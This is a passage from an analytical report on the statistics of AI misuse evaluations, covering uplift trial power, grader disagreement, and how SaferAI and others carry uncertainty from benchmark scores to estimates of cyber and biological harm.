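(1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5 percent level and the 0.842 to 80 percent power. To detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the calculation is 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436, or about 250 people per group. Replacing 0.842 with 1.645 gives the numbers for 95 percent power:

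| True effect, starting from 6.6% | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 860 | 1,500 |
| 2 times | 250 | 440 |
| 3 times | 78 | 137 |
| 5 times | 25 | 44 |

The last row is rough because the formula relies on a normal approximation. Hong and colleagues used a stricter, exact test. With that test, a trial would need about 280 people per group to detect a doubling.

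With 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, the trial had roughly a 40 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate a 36 percent chance for an odds ratio of 2, which is a slightly smaller effect. Five people in the control group succeeded, so the model group would have needed at least 13 successes, a risk ratio of about 2.6, for the difference to be statistically significant.

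Whether the trial was too small depends on how large an effect would be a safety concern. Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning for the smallest such effect, with at least 95 percent power, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase with that power, and its upper limit of 2.62 is evidence against one. But even a doubling would mean 66 more successes if 1,000 people made the attempt. A developer worried about a doubling would need 880 participants, nearly six times as many as in the trial. At 156 hours each, they would spend about 137,000 hours in the laboratory.

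Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for results that are not statistically significant. Researchers state in advance the largest effect they would accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Active Site's result would pass if the largest acceptable risk ratio were 3 but fail if it were 2.

Some researchers doubt that statistical power is the right aim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten participants and argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends measuring success at many points in a task and recording how people use the AI system. Intermediate measurements would also make effects easier to detect. If 20 percent of the control group reached a milestone, about 62 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But reaching an early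 milestone is weaker evidence about finishing the task, and descriptive results cannot provide the upper limit on uplift that a threshold decision requires.

### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

Novices seem to gain much more from models when they can do the whole task at a computer. A study from Scale AI and SecureBio, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. It reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

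The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so people with models were about 3.5 times as accurate. If the control group's accuracy were exactly 5 percent, the interval would correspond to an accuracy of 12 to 27 percent with models, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the control group's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies. The two ratios are fairly close here only because accuracy was low in both groups.

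An effect this large is very unlikely to be chance, although the design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English or psychology, gave all of the roughly 400 answers for six of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues alternated them between working with and without a model in a fixed order. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but something learned with a model on one question may help with the next question without it. Ten people are also a small sample of the ways novices use AI, however many questions each answers. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds, and each typically did one coding task in one condition.

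The benefit depended heavily on what the control group had. On a set of virology questions, average scores rose from 5 to 28 percent. On a long virology task, the control group scored 58 percent and the model group 53, so the models gave no measurable help. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key paper for that task, which removed most of the need to search. They suspect this explains the result, though they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. An attacker who already has the right paper may also get little help from a model.

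Noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the laboratory and computer results. Converted to an odds ratio, Active Site's main result is about 0.78, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0. This interval just overlaps with Zhang and colleagues' interval, but if both trials were measuring the same effect, a gap this large between their results would arise only about 2 percent of the time. Anterola and colleagues, who calculated expected harm for hacking, found the biological evidence too limited to support the same kind of threshold.

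### Trials of written attack plans

Written plans are a compromise between question sets and laboratory work. Researchers can test every stage of an attack on paper, but experts have to guess whether the plan would succeed. In an early trial, published in 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in the viability of their plans (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the result was weak evidence of safety even at the time, and it is now mostly of historical interest because the models dated from the summer of 2023.

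In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report a much larger study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested a model that Amazon had not yet released. They give the sample size as 527, described as teams in one place and participants in another, but the group sizes they list add up to 531.

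One group planned with the model from the start and another planned without it. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues call an improvement in plans written from scratch *generative* uplift and an improvement in existing plans *revisionist* uplift. They count uplift as material only if at least one measure of plan quality improves in both comparisons by at least 10 percent of its range, and both improvements are statistically significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction for the number of measures.

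Gupta and colleagues report material uplift only in the radiological domain. Their written results describe significant generative uplift in that domain's technical scores but name no measure that also passed in the revisionist comparison. They also report that the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. Their account therefore does not establish that the radiological result met their own joint rule. The generative result is still a good reason for caution, and Amazon responded by retraining the model and updating its content filters.

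The revisionist comparison had no group that revised its plans without the model. Plans may have improved on the second day because people had four more hours to work on them, and the comparison could not separate that effect from the model's help even with more participants.

The joint rule also makes it easy to miss real uplift. Suppose a measure has an 80 percent chance of reaching significance in each comparison at the ordinary 5 percent level. With 20 measures, the Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to about 41 percent, and the chance of passing both comparisons is about 17 percent if they are independent. Having many measures offsets some of this loss by giving the study more chances to detect uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for lenient corrections in uplift trials because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and they recommend publishing the uncorrected results as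 well.

In Amazon's follow-up tests, the retrained model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Under such a demanding rule, this is weaker evidence that the retraining worked than it seems, because a domain singled out for its high score will tend to score lower on a second test by chance, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Small trials before release

Developers also publish uplift trials in system cards, usually with far fewer people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with only descriptive statistics.

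If each group had nine people and scores typically varied by half of the group's average, a rough 95 percent interval for uplift would run from about 1.5 to 4.2 for Opus 4 and about 1.0 to 2.8 for Sonnet 4. Under those assumptions, the trial would show that Opus 4 helps, but not that it helps more than Sonnet 4.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures in the group of 12 people with Mythos Preview and 6.6 in the group of 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The control group had 6 people. In an earlier trial, the average with the still older Opus 4.5 was 5.6. The text gives no intervals for these averages.

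The ranking is hard to interpret because Opus 4.6 appears to have helped less than Opus 4.5. That may be chance, or it may reflect a difference between the trials, since the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic's main conclusion is less uncertain, because it would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, and even the best protocol had two.

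However, an average may be the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker needs only one protocol that works, and a group with a poor average could include one person who gets everything right. None of the 12 people with Mythos Preview produced a protocol with no critical failures, but by the formula for zero successes, up to 22 percent of similar users still could. Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, but describes no control group. Without one, graders could judge the plans but could not measure how much the model had contributed.

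Anthropic's exercises with teams are even smaller. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 by comparing two teams that included specialists in plant disease with three teams of general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, and Anthropic concluded that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to establish that, because even if both specialist teams had beaten all three of the others, chance alone would produce that order one time in ten. In a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in June, the generalists had scored higher.

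### Disagreement between graders

Graders add uncertainty, and a confidence interval may include only part of it. Random disagreement among graders reduces a trial's precision, as a smaller sample would. Suppose the true quality of plans has a standard deviation of 2 points, and each grader's scores vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points as well. The variance of a plan's score is then 4 + 4 = 8 with one grader, and 4 + 4/4 = 5 with the average of four. A trial with one grader per plan would need 60 percent more participants to be as precise as one with four.

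In the Amazon study, two technical and two operational experts graded each plan. An extra grader joined when two scores differed by at least 3 points on the 11-point scale, or when two probability estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. The two kinds of expert still disagreed widely. For model-assisted biological plans, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, and the operational experts put it at 19.6 percent. This 17-point gap is larger than the 10 percent improvement that Gupta and colleagues require for material uplift.

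The panels' disagreement affected one of the study's results. Besides uplift, Gupta and colleagues checked whether plans had a high enough chance of success to count as reliable, using the lower of the two panels' averages. For mass casualties in the biological domain, that average was 2.6 percent, below their limit of 4 percent. The mean of the two panels, about 11 percent, would have exceeded the limit. A developer who worries more about missing a danger than about false alarms would have reason to use the mean or the higher figure.

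If graders are equally harsh to everyone, the bias mostly cancels in the comparison between groups, unless they can tell who used a model. In the Amazon study, staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans, but a model's style is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. An expert who takes fluent, orderly writing as a sign of competence would overrate the model group, and one who distrusts such writing would underrate that group. Active Site largely avoided this problem by measuring results with laboratory instruments.

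Estimates of time saved depend even more on judgement. In the June exercise, graders judged two days' work by a two-person team with the model equivalent to between 40 and 95 ordinary working days. Nobody timed a team doing the same work without it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But it objects that this conclusion depends on subjective judgements from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons.

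### Participants who use models poorly

A trial measures how much help its participants got from a model, which may be much less than the model could give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25 percent. In Active Site's trial, some people hardly used the models, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to them. The groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

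Averaging over skilled and unskilled users can hide a large effect. Suppose participants succeed 6.6 percent of the time without a model, and the model raises this fourfold, to 26.4 percent, for people who use it well but does nothing for everyone else. If a third of participants use it well, the average rises by 6.6 points, to 13.2 percent. Detecting that doubling takes 250 people per group, while about 40 per group would be enough if everyone used the model well.

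Active Site gave every participant four hours of training in AI tools before the trial, but within the model group, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. Anthropic saw a similar pattern with Mythos 5.1, where the people who caught the model's errors were mostly those who knew enough to challenge it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may therefore gain more than complete novices, so a null result for novices is poor evidence of how much people with that training would gain.

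Whether participants' poor use of the models is a flaw in a trial depends on whom the developer is worried about. If the concern is an ordinary person acting alone, average participants may be a fair substitute. But a determined attacker could spend months learning to use the models. To represent such an attacker, researchers would need to train participants much more thoroughly or recruit people already skilled with AI.

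### Trials that outlast the models

Models can change while a trial is running. GPT-5 became available to Active Site's participants six weeks into the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The result is therefore an average over a changing set of models, and participants did most of the work with the older ones. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their data collection. Only 11 percent of their participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

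Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A null result becomes less useful with each new release, because it sets no upper limit on the uplift from a more capable model. Evidence of large uplift stays useful for longer, because if an older model helped novices a great deal, a better one will probably help them at least as much, provided the control group still has the same resources.

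Pre-release trials like Anthropic's avoid most of the delay, but they have to be small and short. Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier version of the model and used automated tests to check that the released version had similar capabilities. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using data from past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. This would work only if benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model, and the gap between the computer and laboratory results is a reason to doubt that they do.

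## How is uncertainty carried from test scores to estimated harm?

Even a perfectly precise uplift trial is not enough to estimate how much harm a release could cause, because harm also depends on how many people attempt the real attack and how much damage each success does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers' safety frameworks mostly assess capability without estimating harm. Its method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, uses capability results to estimate harm, with a range of uncertainty at every step.

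### Added harm as a difference

The method builds on the equation introduced earlier, *N* × *P* × *h* (attempts, probability of success and harm per success), and subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it:

added harm per year = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

where 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without. SaferAI splits *N* into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because a model could attract new attackers and also speed up existing ones. That leaves four factors to estimate.

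Calculating the harm added by AI as the difference between two estimates can make the result very uncertain. Suppose the estimated harm is $100 million without AI and $120 million with it, each give or take 50 percent. If the two errors are unrelated, the added harm of $20 million has a range from about −$58 million to $98 million. But many errors affect both estimates. An analyst who overestimates the number of criminal groups will overestimate the harm with and without AI. If both figures are wrong by the same percentage, the range is only $10 million to $30 million. Analysts therefore get a more useful answer by estimating how AI changes a shared baseline than by estimating the two totals separately.

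### From scenarios to indicators

SaferAI's method has six steps. The first is to choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cybercrime, standard lists of each give 560 combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reduces these to nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The selection favors attacks that are already common, so it probably misses kinds of attack that only AI would make possible.

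The second step is to break each scenario into its four factors, and to break the probability of success into the stages an attacker must complete. The cyber stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But each division can leave out routes an expert would have included in a broader estimate, and experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different stages.

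In the third step, analysts use incident reports, police and industry data, and case studies to estimate a baseline for attackers who get no meaningful help from AI. These data are often poor. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, SaferAI's best estimate is that attackers manage to run their code on the victim's machines 50 percent of the time, with a range from 20 to 90 percent. SaferAI warns that the source material for this estimate is weak.

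The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, the measurable quantities used to set the values in the risk model. SaferAI chose two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Uplift trials would measure something closer to the quantity of interest, but SaferAI judged them too expensive and too quickly outdated. The benchmarks fit some factors in the risk model badly. For example, neither tests social engineering, so people have to estimate how much AI helps with phishing from its skill at technical tasks.

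### Questions for the experts

The fifth step connects the benchmarks to the risk factors through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and ranges from specialists. For example, an expert might have to imagine a model for which a particular coding task is the hardest it can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones, and usually fails on harder ones. The expert would then estimate how likely a cybercrime group with full access to that model is to develop a certain kind of malware.

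The expert answers the same question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Suppose the probability of success is 50 percent without AI and the expert's answers are 52, 55, 60, 70 and 75 percent. A model whose ability lies halfway between the third and fourth tasks would get a value of 65 percent. This method assumes that models solve tasks in a fixed order of difficulty, but they do not always do so. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones.

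Each answer has four parts:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

The fourth part can change the result considerably. If two experts both give a range from 10 to 40 percent, but one is 60 percent confident in it and the other 90 percent, the first expert's distribution should be nearly twice as wide as the second's.

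SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts answer alone and give their reasons, discuss their disagreements as a group, and then answer again without having to agree. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 four-part answers. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this scenario, and nine agreed. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask how AI would change any probability that was already at least 85 percent.

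The ranges describe uncertainty about average harm and leave out how much harm varies around that average. Suppose an attack that costs $10 billion happens about once a century. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and experts might be sure that it is below $1 billion a year. There is still about a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 billion. SaferAI's simulation would give a zero probability that expected harm exceeds $1 billion a year. That is correct, but a regulator could easily misread it as no chance of losing $1 billion in any year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates total risk when rare, extreme losses matter most, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

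### Combining the estimates

The sixth step is to combine the estimates. If an attacker must complete every stage, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, which is called an AND gate. Anterola and colleagues take these values from SaferAI's ransomware scenario:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

The stages are gaining access, running code, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, collecting data, copying it out and doing the final damage. The whole attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If the second value were 20 percent instead of 50, the attack would succeed 3 percent of the time. If it were 90 percent, the attack would succeed 15 percent of the time. SaferAI's range for that stage therefore changes the result by a factor of 4.5.

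If any one of several methods is enough and the attacker can try them all, the analyst uses an OR gate:

probability of success = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If phishing works 30 percent of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 20 percent of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who tries both will get in 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 percent of the time. SaferAI also has a CHOICE gate for when trying one method rules out the others. If the attacker chooses phishing three times out of four and the software flaw otherwise, the probability of getting in is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5 percent.

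Multiplying the success probabilities of the stages is correct only if each one is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five stages 90 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 30 percent of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 60 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. But the skilled half succeeds at all five stages 59 percent of the time and the unskilled half almost never does, so the true overall success rate is about 30 percent. An attacker who has passed the first stage is probably skilled, which raises the correct probability for the second stage from 60 to 75 percent. SaferAI asks experts to assume that the attacker has succeeded so far, but the experts have to make this adjustment in their heads.

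SaferAI arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The factors depend on the benchmark result, and total harm depends on the factors. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of expected annual harm.

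Drawing all the factors from the same expert preserves differences in outlook between experts. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors and another thinks it will change nothing. Their totals are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, for an average of 8.5 times. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 1.5⁴, or about 5 times the baseline.

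The simulation also avoids a common mistake, which is to multiply the experts' best guesses. A best guess is usually the most likely value (the mode), and for a lopsided distribution the mean can be much higher. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, which has

mean = (lowest + 4 × mode + highest) / 6

With limits of 1 and 15 and a mode of 2, the mean is 4. An analyst who used the mode instead would halve the expected value of that factor, and the error would multiply across the other factors.

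In principle, the network can also carry uncertainty about the test score. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a model's true ability matches the third benchmark task, where harm doubles, and a 30 percent chance that it matches the fourth, where harm rises sixfold. The expected harm is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 times the baseline. But Murray and colleagues set each benchmark at a single level for their published results, so those results include the experts' uncertainty about what a score means but not uncertainty about the score itself.

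### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

The nine human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary security experts with different backgrounds. The researchers caution against using the exact figures for decisions.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, estimated harm increased the most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The estimates for 2025 models are now out of date because they assumed a model that solves 55 percent of Cybench. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93 percent, according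 to Anterola and colleagues, who rejected the benchmark for that reason. The method can't distinguish between models that can all solve the hardest task.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The explanation generated by the language model was that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction came from the shape of the model's ranges for harm with AI, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. For example, a baseline with limits of 1 and 15 and a mode of 2 has a mean of 4. If the estimate with AI has limits of 1 and 4 and a mode of 2.5, the mean falls to 2.5 even though the mode, which is the best guess, rises by a quarter.

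Murray and colleagues plot the distributions of total risk but do not give their widths as numbers. In almost every scenario, the distribution becomes wider as AI becomes more capable. One result gives a rough idea of the width. When human experts estimated ransomware risk with AI, the mean was above the middle half of the distribution. If that distribution were lognormal (a normal curve on a logarithmic scale), its 90 percent interval would have to extend from one-ninth of the median or less to nine times the median or more.

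They also calculated how much the distribution of total risk would change if each factor were known on its own. No single factor explained the total, and they concluded that all four contribute about equally to the uncertainty. Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because one factor could contribute twice as much as another and still not explain the total. The result does show that better measurements of attackers' success rates would leave much of the uncertainty.

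The results also depended heavily on whether human experts or a language model made the estimates. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 percent on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70 percent lower, their product would be 37 times smaller.

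### The effect of correlation

An error in one factor may come with errors in the others. The effect is easiest to see with three factors, each with a lognormal distribution and a 90 percent interval from a quarter of its median to four times its median. The standard deviation of each factor's logarithm is

*σ* = ln 4 / 1.645 = 0.84

When factors are multiplied, their logarithms add. If the factors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add too, so the standard deviation of the total is √3 × 0.84 = 1.46. The 90 percent interval for the product then extends by a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.46), or about 11, on either side of the median. If the factors are fully correlated, the standard deviations of the logarithms add instead, giving 2.53, and the interval extends by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 on either side.

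The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(*σ*²/2), so correlation raises the mean as well as widening the interval:

| Correlation between the factors' logarithms | 90% interval, either side of the median | Mean divided by median | Chance of exceeding 10 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11-fold | 2.9 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 30-fold | 8.4 | 13% |
| 1 | 64-fold | 24 | 18% |

Suppose the median estimate of added harm is $100 million a year and a regulator will accept an expected harm of up to $1 billion. If the factors are independent, the expected harm is $290 million and the model passes. Correlation between the factors raises the expected harm, to $2.4 billion if they are fully correlated, even though the estimate for each factor stays the same. The model fails if the correlation is above about 0.58, so an analyst who assumes independence for simplicity is also deciding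 that the model passes.

We have good reason to expect the factors to be positively correlated. If attackers succeed more often, more people will want to try. If testers failed to bring out a model's full capability, every factor that depends on the test result will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such weak elicitation to outweigh every other parameter if they included it, because it would affect all their risk models at once. Some correlations are negative, however. Attackers with better tools may choose richer, better-defended targets, which raises the damage per success but lowers the success rate. If two of the three factors had a correlation of −0.5 and the third were independent, the interval would extend only a factor of 7 above and below the central estimate.

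SaferAI's simulation captures some of these connections. The factors share a benchmark result, and the simulation draws them all from one expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. A Bayesian network can also include common causes, such as the attacker's skill, as separate quantities. But Murray and colleagues chose not to use the more advanced methods for correlation in their cyber models, and they do not measure how the number of attackers depends on the probability of success. If the positive correlations outweigh the negative ones, their intervals are probably too narrow.

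Correlation between the factors also affects how much a better evaluation would help. If the factors are independent, a perfect measurement of the success rate would narrow the interval for total harm only from 11-fold to 7-fold. The same measurement would also determine the other two factors if all three were fully correlated. The actual benefit is probably somewhere in between, and an analyst cannot tell where without estimating the correlations.

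### A cyber figure without intervals

Anterola and colleagues use the same equation without the simulation. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack and give each factor a single value. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service.

One of the ten types is ransomware attacks on large organisations, with a baseline of 50,000 attempts a year. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 10 percent more attempts, that 60 percent of these succeed and that each success costs $4 million, so the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion. The 60 percent is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones. The exact interval for that rate is 26 to 88 percent, which would put the added harm between $5.2 billion and $17.6 billion.

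The total is much less sensitive to the test result. Only two of the ten types use the success rate from The Last Ones, and across the same interval the total moves from about $58 billion to $76 billion. For a model that never completed the range, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because nearly all of that comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks, for which Anterola and colleagues chose the values themselves. The estimated cost of cybercrime today scales every figure and has a far larger effect. Across its 90 percent interval, the total runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

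Anterola and colleagues also multiply the values for the seven stages of the attack, as in the AND-gate example, and get a success rate of 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent from the test. They treat the gap as an unresolved disagreement between two estimates of the same quantity. But at least three of the seven values match SaferAI's estimates for attackers without AI, so part of the gap may be the effect of AI. The 8.4 percent also comes from attacks on businesses with real defences, while The Last Ones is a simulation.

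A more serious problem is that the calculation counts only the extra attacks. It assumes that the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts gain nothing from the model. If AI raised everyone's success rate from 50 to 60 percent, the added harm from this type of attack would be (55,000 × 0.6 − 50,000 × 0.5) × $4 million = $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The only strong claim Anterola and colleagues make from these figures is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. With their central baseline, the claim would fail only if all the assumed increases in attacks, mostly between 10 and 20 percent, were about 68 times too large. That margin is wide, but they assume no benefit from defenders' use of AI. They estimate $0.32 billion of harm if access is limited to vetted users, about 1/200 of their figure for public access, but they cite no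 data for the multipliers that produce this reduction.

They give no figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to observe attempts, successes and losses, at least roughly, while sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three terms of the equation would be hypothetical. Experts could estimate each stage of such an attack, but nobody has published estimates that cover every stage and several companies accept.

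The equation still helps show which measurements are missing. If novices already succeed at a stage half the time, AI can at most double their overall chance of success by helping with that stage. If they succeed 1 percent of the time, it could raise the overall chance up to a hundredfold. Most biological tests measure knowledge and planning, while the main obstacles are physical work and practical skill. A high score on these tests may therefore mean little added harm today, but Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening those obstacles.

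### Time as the link between capability and harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate harm from the time an attacker is willing to spend. Their model concerns novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Leaving aside the effect of safeguards, it gives

added harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ [*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₀(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

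where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage per success and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers invest. The curves *p*₁(*t*) and *p*₀(*t*) give the chance of success after time *t* with and without AI. Specialists estimate most of these inputs and use dangerous-capability evaluations to set the curve with AI.

With invented figures, the integral becomes a short sum:

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added success, weighted by share |
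|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.35 points |
| 3 months | 25% | 1% | 4% | 0.75 points |
| 1 year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.50 points |

The average chance of success rises by 1.6 percentage points. With five attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the added harm is $80 million a year. The most persistent 5 percent of attackers account for almost a third of that. If they were 10 percent of attackers and the one-month group were 65 percent, the added harm would be about $104 million a year.

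This approach makes good use of uplift trials, which measure what people achieve in a fixed time. But Active Site's participants had only eight weeks, so their results give little direct evidence about someone who works for a year. The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, which leaves out the possibility that AI attracts new attackers. In the example, if attempts also doubled to ten a year, the added harm would be 10 × 2.35 percent × $1 billion minus 5 × 0.75 percent × $1 billion, or about $198 million.

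Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest handling the uncertainty with conservative choices, but warn that too much caution could needlessly burden developers. If an analyst takes the upper limit of the interval for each of the three lognormal factors, the product is 64 times the median, the same as the upper limit under full correlation. If the factors are independent, the product would exceed that value only about 0.2 percent of the time. A developer who reports a "conservative" estimate should therefore state how cautious both the total and each input are.

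### Regression on past trials

A third alternative replaces part of the expert judgement with data. Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to predict uplift from benchmark scores would use a regression, which fits a line through the results of past trials and reads off the value for a new model. The uncertainty of a single prediction is roughly

standard error = *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

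where *s* is the typical distance of past results from the line, *n* the number of trials, *x* the new model's score and *x̄* the average of the past scores *xᵢ*. The last term grows as the new model moves away from the models already tested.

Suppose six trials used models with benchmark scores of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent, and the logarithm of the uplift ratio typically falls 0.3 from the line fitted to the results. For a new model that scores 50 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from the predicted ratio divided by about 2.5 to the predicted ratio multiplied by about 2.5. For a model that scores 90 percent, the factor is about 3.6. If the line predicts that this second model will triple people's success rate, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 11, which includes the possibility that the model doesn't help at all. Even this interval assumes that the line stays straight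 beyond a score of 70 percent, and a new frontier model will usually score above the tested range.

Real trials would be harder to combine than these six. They have used different tasks, participants and control groups, and some of their results, such as Active Site's, are very uncertain. If a regression combined laboratory trials with computer-based ones, a difference between tasks could look like an effect of the model's score. The regression would also only estimate uplift from capability. To estimate expected harm, a developer would still need to know roughly how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do, and past uplift trials contain no data on either.

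## What data could show that the estimates are right?

Analysts usually test an estimate by comparing it with held-out data, meaning outcomes they did not use to build it. Weather forecasters, for example, routinely check whether it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which they gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Nobody can test the full chain from test score to harm this way, because data on harmful outcomes are almost entirely missing.

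### Missing outcomes

Suppose developers have judged 20 models safe enough to release and no disaster has followed. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of such releases that end in disaster is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. Bringing the bound down to 1 percent would take 299 releases without a disaster.

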